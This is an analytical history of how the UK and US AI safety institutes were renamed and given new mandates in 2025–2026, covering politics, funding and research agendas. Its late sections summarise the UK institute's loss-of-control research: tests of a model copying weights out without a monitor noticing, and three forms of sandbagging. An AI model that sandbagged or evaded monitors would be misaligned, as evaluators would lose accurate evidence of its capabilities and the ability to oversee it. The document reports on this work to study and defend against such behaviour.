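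Some people doubted Britain's stated reasons for not signing. On the Monday of the summit, after the American objections had become public, Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On the Tuesday the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons or position. The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025) quotes an unnamed Labour MP who thought Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US", and a government source who denied any attempt to curry favour. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas, an Oxford professor, suggested that Britain was motivated both by strategic alignment with the United States and by its existing preference for lighter regulation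 than the EU's. This seems the most plausible reading, because it doesn't require the stated reasons to be false.

The Labour MP also warned that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might cut off the institute's access to their latest models, given how hands-off Trump was becoming. The MP argued that Britain should therefore build up its ability to regulate and stop pushing for regulation. The Guardian printed this argument at length in an early version of its article and later shortened it. Ministers ended up doing more or less what the MP recommended, since they kept the institute and shelved the bill. The worry about access was reasonable, although when access came into doubt in September 2026, the cause was a request from the Trump administration, and the institute's new name had not prevented it.

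### The announcement of 14 February

Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported the renaming on 13 February, citing sources, and quoted a statement in which Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle formally announced the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign policy officials.

The UK government opened its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (the Plan for Change is Labour's list of targets for the parliament), by stating that national security and the protection of citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that they "will continue to be a driving principle", which describes an existing policy rather than a new one.

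The department listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyberattacks had been the institute's first subjects for misuse testing in 2023. Fraud and child abuse images belong more to ordinary policing. They were the reason for the only new unit in the announcement, a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's jobs was to look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child abuse images, to support a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose.

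The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. In Munich, Kyle described the task as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The press release also names the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners.

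The clause in the press release that drew most attention was that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The future tense suggests a change, but Kyle used the present tense in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said that the institute's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and are not politicians. The institute had never set out to decide that. Its founding paper had proposed measuring whether models produce biased outputs, which does not require ruling on what people may say. The mention of freedom of speech was even odder, since nobody had asked the institute to police it. The clause makes more sense as reassurance for people who suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for censorship, a suspicion Vance had voiced about European regulation three days earlier. The press release also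 matches the distinction Vance drew, since it includes child protection in the institute's work and excludes speech. However, Kyle's plans on child abuse images predated Vance's speech, so the match is only suggestive.

The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle did in Munich. He listed the undermining of human control among the subjects the scientists wanted to understand. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), "would be catastrophic". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with the potential for AI "running amok", and asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. That conclusion was wrong, though anyone working from the press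 release could have drawn it.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include Chinese models and those that anyone can download. Earlier in the speech, he had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. Britain would share the test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute would therefore test a wider range of models, but outsiders would learn less from its testing.

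Kyle said that in 2024 models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried. But he promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

### The agreement with Anthropic

On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic that he and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding. It is mainly about exploring how AI could help people find government information and services online. Further possibilities include scientific research, support for start-ups, secure supply chains for AI, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models across the economy.

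Under the one clause that concerns the institute, Anthropic and DSIT would continue their joint research on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems". The rest of the memorandum came from a new Sovereign AI unit, which the government had set up to pursue the economic side of its AI plans. DSIT was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with public services while its institute depended on Anthropic's consent to test the company's models. Nothing in the memorandum weakens the tests, but DSIT now had a second reason to stay on good terms with the company. The institute had already learned in 2023, when it asked for model weights, how much it might have to give up to stay on good terms.

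### What Kyle promised Parliament

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release, and in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus". The claim isn't literally true, because the same announcement introduced a new team, gave the defence laboratory a role and explicitly excluded bias. It is more accurate about the core of the programme, since most of the changes were additions and bias, the only subject Kyle removed, had already become a lower priority for the institute during 2024.

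On 24 February Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee (Kyle, 2025), and made a written statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). These documents deserve more weight than the press release because MPs can hold a minister to what he tells Parliament.

| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter and statement, 24 February |
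|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | "Catastrophic" | Risks "from the models themselves" |
| Bias | The institute "will not focus on" it | Scientists do not decide what counts as bias | Other DSIT programmes deal with it |
| Foreign and open models | Not mentioned | The institute will test them | The institute will test them |
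| Continuity | The work "won't change" | The name matches public expectations | The name reflects priorities the team "always focussed on" |
| Statutory basis | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Kyle still warned about loss of control, but in weaker terms. He dropped the word "catastrophic" but said that danger might come from the models as well as from people who misuse them, and told Parliament that the country must not ignore such risks. In the statement he called the institute "critical to this mission". His words do not bind later ministers, but one who wanted to treat loss of control as outside a security body's remit would have to explain why the minister who created the name had told Parliament otherwise.

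Kyle also answered a question Meyer had put to the government ten days earlier, about who would now monitor bias in AI. Meyer had received no reply by the time his article appeared. Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that AI is adopted safely and responsibly across the economy. Both may be useful, but neither, as he described them, involves testing frontier models for bias before release, which the founding paper had envisaged as a job for the institute.

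Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work, but he made no promises about its budget, staff or freedom to publish. He also did not repeat the government's 13 January commitment to a statute for the institute. That omission mattered more to the institute's long-term security than the new name, because it left the institute a directorate of his ministry.

### Critics and defenders

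Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, made the main case against excluding bias from the institute's work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes his worry that the government was leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" after promising to tackle them through the institute. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against AI. His argument was awkward for ministers, who wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he connected the renaming with the refusal to sign in Paris and saw both as a move away from safety and towards national security.

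Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI. He argued that if the government stopped examining the data that companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

The AI Now Institute's objection was about security and had little to do with bias. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear the models for military use before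 they were ready. She also wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry. The Anthropic agreement, announced the same day, went against that separation.

Other critics thought the institute was already too concerned with danger. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, accused the government of "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Birtwistle saw the same announcement as a retreat from the old mission because he was judging the institute by its founding remit, while Bhatti was judging it by what it mostly did.

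The trade press accepted that the institute's focus had shifted, and sometimes exaggerated the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute as now dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, although the press release put weapons first and gave more space to child abuse images than to hacking.

Hogarth defended the new name in the press release, saying the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The make-up of the first advisory board and the choice of early tests both support him. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had launched the institute in 2023 as the first state-backed body focused on "advanced AI safety for the public interest". When Rishi Sunak announced it, he said it would cover "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.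 Hogarth's claim fairly describes most of the testing, but the institute had been given a broader job. The new name also fitted some of the testing badly. Research on loss of control had been a priority from the beginning, and Kyle spent several paragraphs of his Munich speech explaining why a security institute should do it.

### Who chose the new name

Kyle formally renamed the institute. "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," he said in Munich, and he also used the first person when he spoke about the instruction to test foreign models and the criminal misuse team. He didn't need anyone's permission because the institute was part of his department.

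It is harder to tell when he decided and whether the institute's leaders had asked for the change. The action plan of 13 January still used the old name. On 11 February a Downing Street spokesman defended the refusal in Paris by saying that Britain continued to support "our AI Safety Institute", according to a Times report reproduced by Storyfa. Two days later the memorandum with Anthropic used the new name, which Axios also knew.

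Vance's speech probably did not prompt the renaming, because ministers would have had only three days to agree a joint team with the Home Office, arrange the role of the defence laboratory and finish negotiating with Anthropic. More likely, the plan was already under way when Vance spoke, and Downing Street used the old name because the new one was not yet public. Ministers could tell what the new administration thought without the speech. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and CSIS reports widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon lose the word "safety" too.

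The change may also have had domestic motives. Labour had made national security a pillar of its Plan for Change, and a body that catches fraudsters and protects children is easier to explain to voters than one that studies the behaviour of language models. That could explain the word "security" and the criminal misuse team. It explains less well the statement that the institute would not focus on "freedom of speech", which addressed a complaint much more prominent in Washington than in Britain.

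There is little evidence of what the institute's staff thought of the change. Hogarth, the chair, endorsed it in his own ministry's press release, but if he had disagreed, he would probably have stayed silent rather than object. No public statement from February 2025 shows the institute's researchers proposing a new name or resisting one. Ministers and their advisers seem to have written the disclaimers about bias and speech, which addressed a political suspicion rather than a scientific question. The passages on human control are closer to the institute's own research agenda, and its staff may well have supplied them. If so, the scientists kept the subject they cared about most in the minister's speech, but not in the press release that most journalists read.

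## The Trump administration gives the US institute a new name and mission, January–July 2025

While British ministers were preparing a new name for their institute, the US AI Safety Institute was in danger of losing almost all its staff. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and within hours repealed Executive Order 14110, the source of the institute's mandate, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts. The institute survived the repeal, but the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued a memo the same day that posed a bigger threat. It suggested that agencies consider firing their "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent hires and much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation because the institute was so new. Dean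 Ball, a policy analyst who joined the White House that spring, described the threat as existential in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

Three days after his inauguration, Trump ordered a review, due within 180 days, of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), officials were to suspend, revise or rescind anything they found to be a barrier to American dominance in AI. The review covered much of the centre's work.

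The centre also had few senior people to defend it. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year to run a standards organisation. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, left on 5 February (Insurance Journal, 2025). She wrote in a farewell post that no other group in the federal government could match the centre's technical skill. Nobody from the centre was invited to the Paris summit the following week, according to Axios (2025).

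At his confirmation hearing in late January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, praised NIST's scientists and their knowledge of AI. He said he wanted a "light-touch" approach in which the rest of the world followed American standards. Axios (2025) reported in early February that several groups that campaign for responsible AI had endorsed him, partly because he supported NIST's work on standards.

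### The feared cuts and the actual ones

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme, and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure and reported that some employees had already received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many people to dismiss. By the next day, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

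The actual cut, on Monday 3 March, was about one-seventh as large: NIST fired 73 probationary employees. People familiar with the dismissals told Axios (2025) that 42 of them worked in the semiconductor offices and none were technical staff. The centre was not cut, and it was renamed three months later.

Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits pushback from Congress, general support in the tech industry and the staff's technical expertise. A less flattering explanation is that the whole campaign against probationary staff was faltering. The Office of Personnel Management added a paragraph to its memo clarifying that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and a federal judge told it to rescind its directive. The National Science Foundation then took back about half of the 170 people it had dismissed. The centre's staff were at risk mainly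 because they were new, so a general retreat from firing new staff would have helped them whatever anyone thought of AI safety. Lobbying probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much.

The centre also had a connection with Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was driving the cuts. His AI company, xAI, had not joined the centre's consortium, but it had signed a testing agreement under Biden that neither side announced. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, revealed the agreement on a podcast on 4 March. Some former officials and industry observers thought the agreement was a good sign for the centre.

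### Who argued for keeping it

The centre's supporters were already using the language of national competition before Trump's election. More than 45 organisations argued in a 2024 letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, that without such a body the United States risked ceding leadership to other countries, which were developing their own AI tests and standards. The Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker co-sponsored the Senate bill to make the centre permanent. Jay Obernolte's House bill left "safety" out of the proposed name but kept it in the purpose, which was to ensure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*.

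On 5 February 2025, the day Kelly left, Obernolte told the House Science Committee that he would reintroduce the bill to codify the institute (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). Two weeks later, with the layoffs apparently imminent, his office declined to comment to Axios, as did the offices of Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Chuck Schumer, the senators who had led bipartisan work on AI. If pushback from Congress helped to save the centre, much of it must have happened in private.

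Advocacy groups objected more loudly. On the day the news broke, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the plans an alarming threat. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense, because the government would lose its ability to detect when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological dangers. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

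Some of them were already willing to give up the name. When Britain renamed its institute, Carson had said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (quoted in MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, advised Trump and Lutnick to keep the technical staff even if they wanted a different policy.

On 10 March eight organisations wrote to Lutnick, including the trade associations TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association as well as Carson's and Green-Lowe's groups. In i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), the signatories traced NIST's work on AI to an executive order from Trump's first term, recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and proposed to align the agency's standards work with "security and economic imperatives". They defended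 NIST but did not mention its AI Safety Institute, which left Lutnick free to decide what to do with the institute. The week before, Americans for Responsible Innovation had supported the institute by name in a separate letter to Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

The joint letter came a week after the firings, so it cannot be why NIST spared its technical staff. But more cuts were still possible. According to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*, agencies had to submit plans for further layoffs to the White House by the end of that week, and Lutnick's department had already disbanded two expert panels on economic data and fired hundreds of employees at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

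In March, OpenAI proposed to the White House that the government keep the centre but make it a single, efficient "front door" for AI companies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) interpret the proposal, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, as a way to simplify companies' dealings with federal agencies and spare them a patchwork of state laws.

On 14 March, Brookings, a Washington think tank, made one of the fullest cases for the centre. It wanted Congress to authorise the centre permanently and fund well-paid, nonpartisan experts. It argued that voluntary government testing would help American industry, because companies that rushed untested models to market would scare off customers. But it considered "safety institute" a misnomer. NIST's own risk framework treats safety as only one of several qualities of trustworthy AI, and Brookings thought the word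 evoked "science fantasy" about machines out of control. It wanted the centre to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and other risks it considered realistic. Although Brookings supported the centre, it was willing to drop loss of control, the risk that had drawn many of the original experts into the field.

By May the debate had turned to funding. A coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025) urged the House to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, to help stop people from using AI to undermine public safety and national security. The signatories pointed out that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024 and carried the cut into 2025. The Trump administration was proposing to cut it again.

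### New instructions for the consortium

The administration began to change the centre's vocabulary in March, three months before it changed the name. NIST first revised the cooperative research and development agreement that each consortium member signs. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and added an instruction to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) summarises the changes, which Wired first reported.

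The new language fairly clearly came from Trump's January order, which had called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". British ministers had told their institute not to focus on bias at all, whereas the Americans kept the word but changed its meaning from unfair treatment of some groups of people, which had been NIST's concern under Biden, to political slant. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive was reaching NIST's own scientists as well as their outside partners, which was uncomfortable for an agency that prizes its apolitical reputation.

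Conservatives outside government were also suspicious of the consortium. In March the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, used freedom of information law to request messages between the centre's staff and consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". The request is evidence that the group suspected the centre of policing speech, but it is not evidence that the centre had done so.

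### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In its most quoted passage, he complained that national security had long served as a "guise" for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that the centre would ensure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" the following day.

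Lutnick's statement is also hard to match with anything the centre had done, since it could not regulate or censor anybody. By "regulations" he may have meant Biden's executive order, which had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers share test results. Brookings, though friendly to the centre, acknowledged that many people had criticised this use of the law. "Censorship" more likely refers to the federal government's broader interest in misinformation, which was also what the Alliance Defending Freedom was looking for.

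The department then listed six tasks, several of which combine old and new duties. The table separates them by subject and compares each with the centre's mission under Biden.

| Subject | Mission under Biden | Statement of 3 June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Among the dangers to test for | The named examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
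| Contact with industry | Main contact for testing frontier models | Main contact for testing and research on commercial AI | Kept |
| Work with security agencies | TRAINS taskforce | Joint methods and evaluations | Kept |
| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security of AI systems | Narrowed |
| Loss of control | Among the dangers in Biden's order | Not named | Narrowed |
| Bias and individual rights | Guidance on discrimination and privacy | Not named | Dropped |
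| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not named | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Tests of their abilities, adoption, backdoors and influence | New |
| Foreign regulation | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome" rules on American technology | New |
| International standards | A level playing field among allies | American "dominance" | New |

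The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the text, "safety" appears only as part of the old name, while three of the six tasks concern security in some form, covering the protection of AI systems, testing for risks to national security and finding weaknesses in foreign products. The word "innovation" does not appear in any of the six. The name therefore describes the administration's attitude to industry better than it describes the centre's work, much of which is security testing.

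The centre was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is open to interpretation. The listed risks are only examples, so a director who wanted to study loss of control could point to a test in which a model evaded its operators, but an official who shared Brookings' view could exclude the subject as speculation. The list omits nuclear risks, which the TRAINS taskforce had covered.

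The department cut more from the part of the mission that concerned rights. In 2024 the centre's mission had included "national security, public safety, and individual rights", as ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarised it. Kelly had also prioritised watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

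The interest in foreign systems clearly grew out of the January release of a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Brookings cited tests in which the security firm Enkrypt AI found the model more likely than comparable American ones to produce malicious code and material on chemical and biological weapons. Supporters of the institute's old and new missions could both want Chinese models tested.

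Opposing foreign regulation is a stranger task for a measurement laboratory. Only seven months earlier, the United States had launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco so that governments could work together on testing. Now the centre was to test American products and also argue against other governments' rules for them. These duties could conflict, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous would give a foreign regulator a good reason to act.

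### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. NIST (2026) counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. The Commerce Department is involved in over 60 of them, while NIST leads 31 and supports another 15.

The plan largely turned the centre's June tasks into presidential policy. It assigned the centre to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It went further than Lutnick had by also assigning the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre was also to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and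 resistance to attack. Its duties therefore included some work on loss of control, which Lutnick's list had omitted. NIST was to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

The plan came without new money and did not give the centre a statutory basis. Ball, who had led the drafting, said in the podcast interview *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that the plan did not call for moving money between agency budgets. The White House had gone through each action with the agencies responsible and scaled some back to fit their staff and funds.

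### A change of priorities, or only of label

Carvão and colleagues see the renaming as a choice between two visions of AI policy, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, the other with speed and global competitiveness. They also analysed the 10,068 public comments that the White House received while preparing the Action Plan. Nearly 94% of civil society groups focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer limits. These figures show that the administration was moving away from what most civil society groups had asked for. They are weaker evidence about the centre, because commenters were asked about national AI policy, months before the centre was renamed.

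The tasks themselves are better evidence of a change in priorities. The department removed individual rights from them and replaced cooperation abroad with resistance to foreign rules. An article in Tech Policy Press concluded that the renamed centre seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, though it conceded that the old one had also been a place for America to assert its dominance.

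MeriTalk, however, took Lutnick to mean that the centre would not abandon safety concerns, and Nextgov expected it to keep writing guidance and running tests. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) supports this view, reporting on 29 May that an early draft of the press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. A scientist who was testing in May whether models could help people work with pathogens could have continued in July, under the same kind of voluntary agreement and with the same partner agencies.

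The testing seems to have continued much as before, but the centre's purpose changed. The tests were meant to help developers and governments reduce harm under Biden, and under Lutnick they were also supposed to help American companies win. The department had also told the centre to take the companies' side against foreign regulators.

### Who chose the terms

The official account is only that Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump". The department used that phrase first, and NIST (2025) repeated it to its advisory committee a week after the announcement. It establishes who had the authority but not who drafted the institute's task list, since presidents seldom write those for small offices.

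Most of the vocabulary in Lutnick's June statement was already in use. The eight organisations had suggested the words "security" and "standards" to him in March. OpenAI's "front door" resembles the centre's role as industry's "primary point of contact", though Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute a similar role in testing frontier models. A few White House staff had a first draft of the Action Plan on their computers by early May, and the published plan describes the threat from foreign AI systems in almost the same words as Lutnick's statement. White House and Commerce Department officials had probably shared text, although it isn't clear who wrote it first.

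The administration's reasons for rejecting the word "safety" seem to have been political. Ball said on his last day in the job that under Biden, people worried about catastrophic risk had often been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to insert a political agenda into AI systems. He complained that officials would say they were worried about biological weapons and also about a model misgendering someone. This was his own view, but he said that concern about such an agenda had helped draw him into AI policy. Anyone who shared that concern would have been suspicious of a technical body with "safety" in its title, even if many of its tests concerned pathogens.

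Two people told Axios on 29 May that the administration still planned to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. If they were right, the administration dropped "safety" from the name in the five days before the announcement.

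## What the British institute kept and dropped, 2025–2026

In February 2025 the minister, Peter Kyle, promised that the renamed institute's work would not change. By December its new director, Adam Beaumont, had written in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). Beaumont had joined only a few months earlier, and annual reviews tend to present whatever happened as a plan. Still, the two accounts differ, and the institute's plans and publications are the best way to check them.

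The fullest plan is a research agenda that DSIT released on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other teams work on remedies. The table compares the agenda with the remit of 2023 and 2024.

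| Topic | Founding remit | Agenda of May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | A testing priority | "Dual-use science", with the details withheld | Kept |
| Cyber misuse | A testing priority | More than 80 automated tests, plus probing by experts | Kept |
| Ordinary crime | No team of its own | A domain of its own | Added |
| Safeguards | A testing priority | Attacks on safeguards and research on better ones | Kept |
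| Loss of control | A testing priority | Tests, plus separate teams for control and alignment | Expanded |
| Manipulation and psychological harm | Part of societal impacts | "Human influence" | Kept |
| Effects on the economy and institutions | Part of societal impacts | "Societal resilience" | Expanded |
| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | No domain | Dropped |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | No domain | Dropped |

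The institute described how it chose topics in two slightly different ways. In one passage, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. In another, its domains are risks that could do both. Most of its societal work would fail the second test, but in practice the institute followed the first. Its list of large-scale risks includes some that don't require a hostile actor, such as people relying too much on AI, disruption to the labour market and unreliable health advice.

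The criminal misuse team was the only new unit in Kyle's announcement, and the agenda gives an example of its work. The institute worked with other government departments to write a set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. It reworded them to make a larger set, put them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the tests so far used only text and single questions, and that they measured whether a model would help rather than how useful its help was. Much of the February press release was about child sexual abuse material, but in May the institute described this as an emerging area that it was exploring.

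Bias is the clearest omission from the institute's 2025 agenda. The institute's 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations came with summaries of two case studies, one on misuse and one on bias, according to We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*, an entry in a Canadian collection of resources on inclusive AI. The agenda has no successor to the bias case study or to the software that the founding paper proposed for finding bias in training data.

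### Loss of control and alignment

The security institute kept the more speculative risks on its agenda, with three teams working on loss of control. The first, Autonomous Systems, measures whether models could get around the controls on them and whether they are inclined to try. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team then builds a test for each ability a model would need. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying another model's weights out of the system without a monitoring model noticing.

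The team was particularly worried about "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides what it can do. It planned to test for three versions. A model might misbehave so rarely that a small sample of tests would miss it, wait until it saw evidence that the date was later than any pre-release test, or underperform only when it recognised a test. Any of these would undermine the institute's other findings, including those about weapons and hacking, which also depend on the model trying its best.

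The second team works on control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted. The third works on alignment. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post from the AI Security Institute the day after the agenda appeared, defined the team's subject as systems that pursue a harmful course on their own and "are not under human control". The team thought no known technical remedy would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence.

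The alignment team's first goal is honesty, on the grounds that a dishonest system could hide any other problem. Part of its approach is to look for mathematical proofs, which it calls asymptotic guarantees, that if a training process has converged, the resulting system will have some property, such as answering truthfully. The team also needs separate evidence that real training does converge. One candidate process is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, proposed with colleagues in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a human judge a question that is too hard to judge alone. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The team was optimistic about solving this but expected that the solutions might rest on strict assumptions.

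This is very different from catching fraudsters, and more ambitious than what the institute promised at its founding. techUK (2024) summarised its plan for basic research then as combining "novel approaches to safer systems" with better test methods and tools for governing AI.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also began funding outside research on alignment. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The original backers included two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment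 funds joined in the second wave.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, issued during the AI Impact Summit, calls the project the institute's "flagship".

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and passed the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty succeeded. They were spread over eight countries, and support included computing resources as well as grants, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft and OpenAI fund UK AI alignment project*. Individual grants can be worth up to £1 million. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*,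 gives a minimum of £50,000 for the second round, which the institute planned to open that summer. If the first round used the whole £27 million, the average award was about £450,000.

The institute describes three of the projects in some detail:

- LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The project also tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it.
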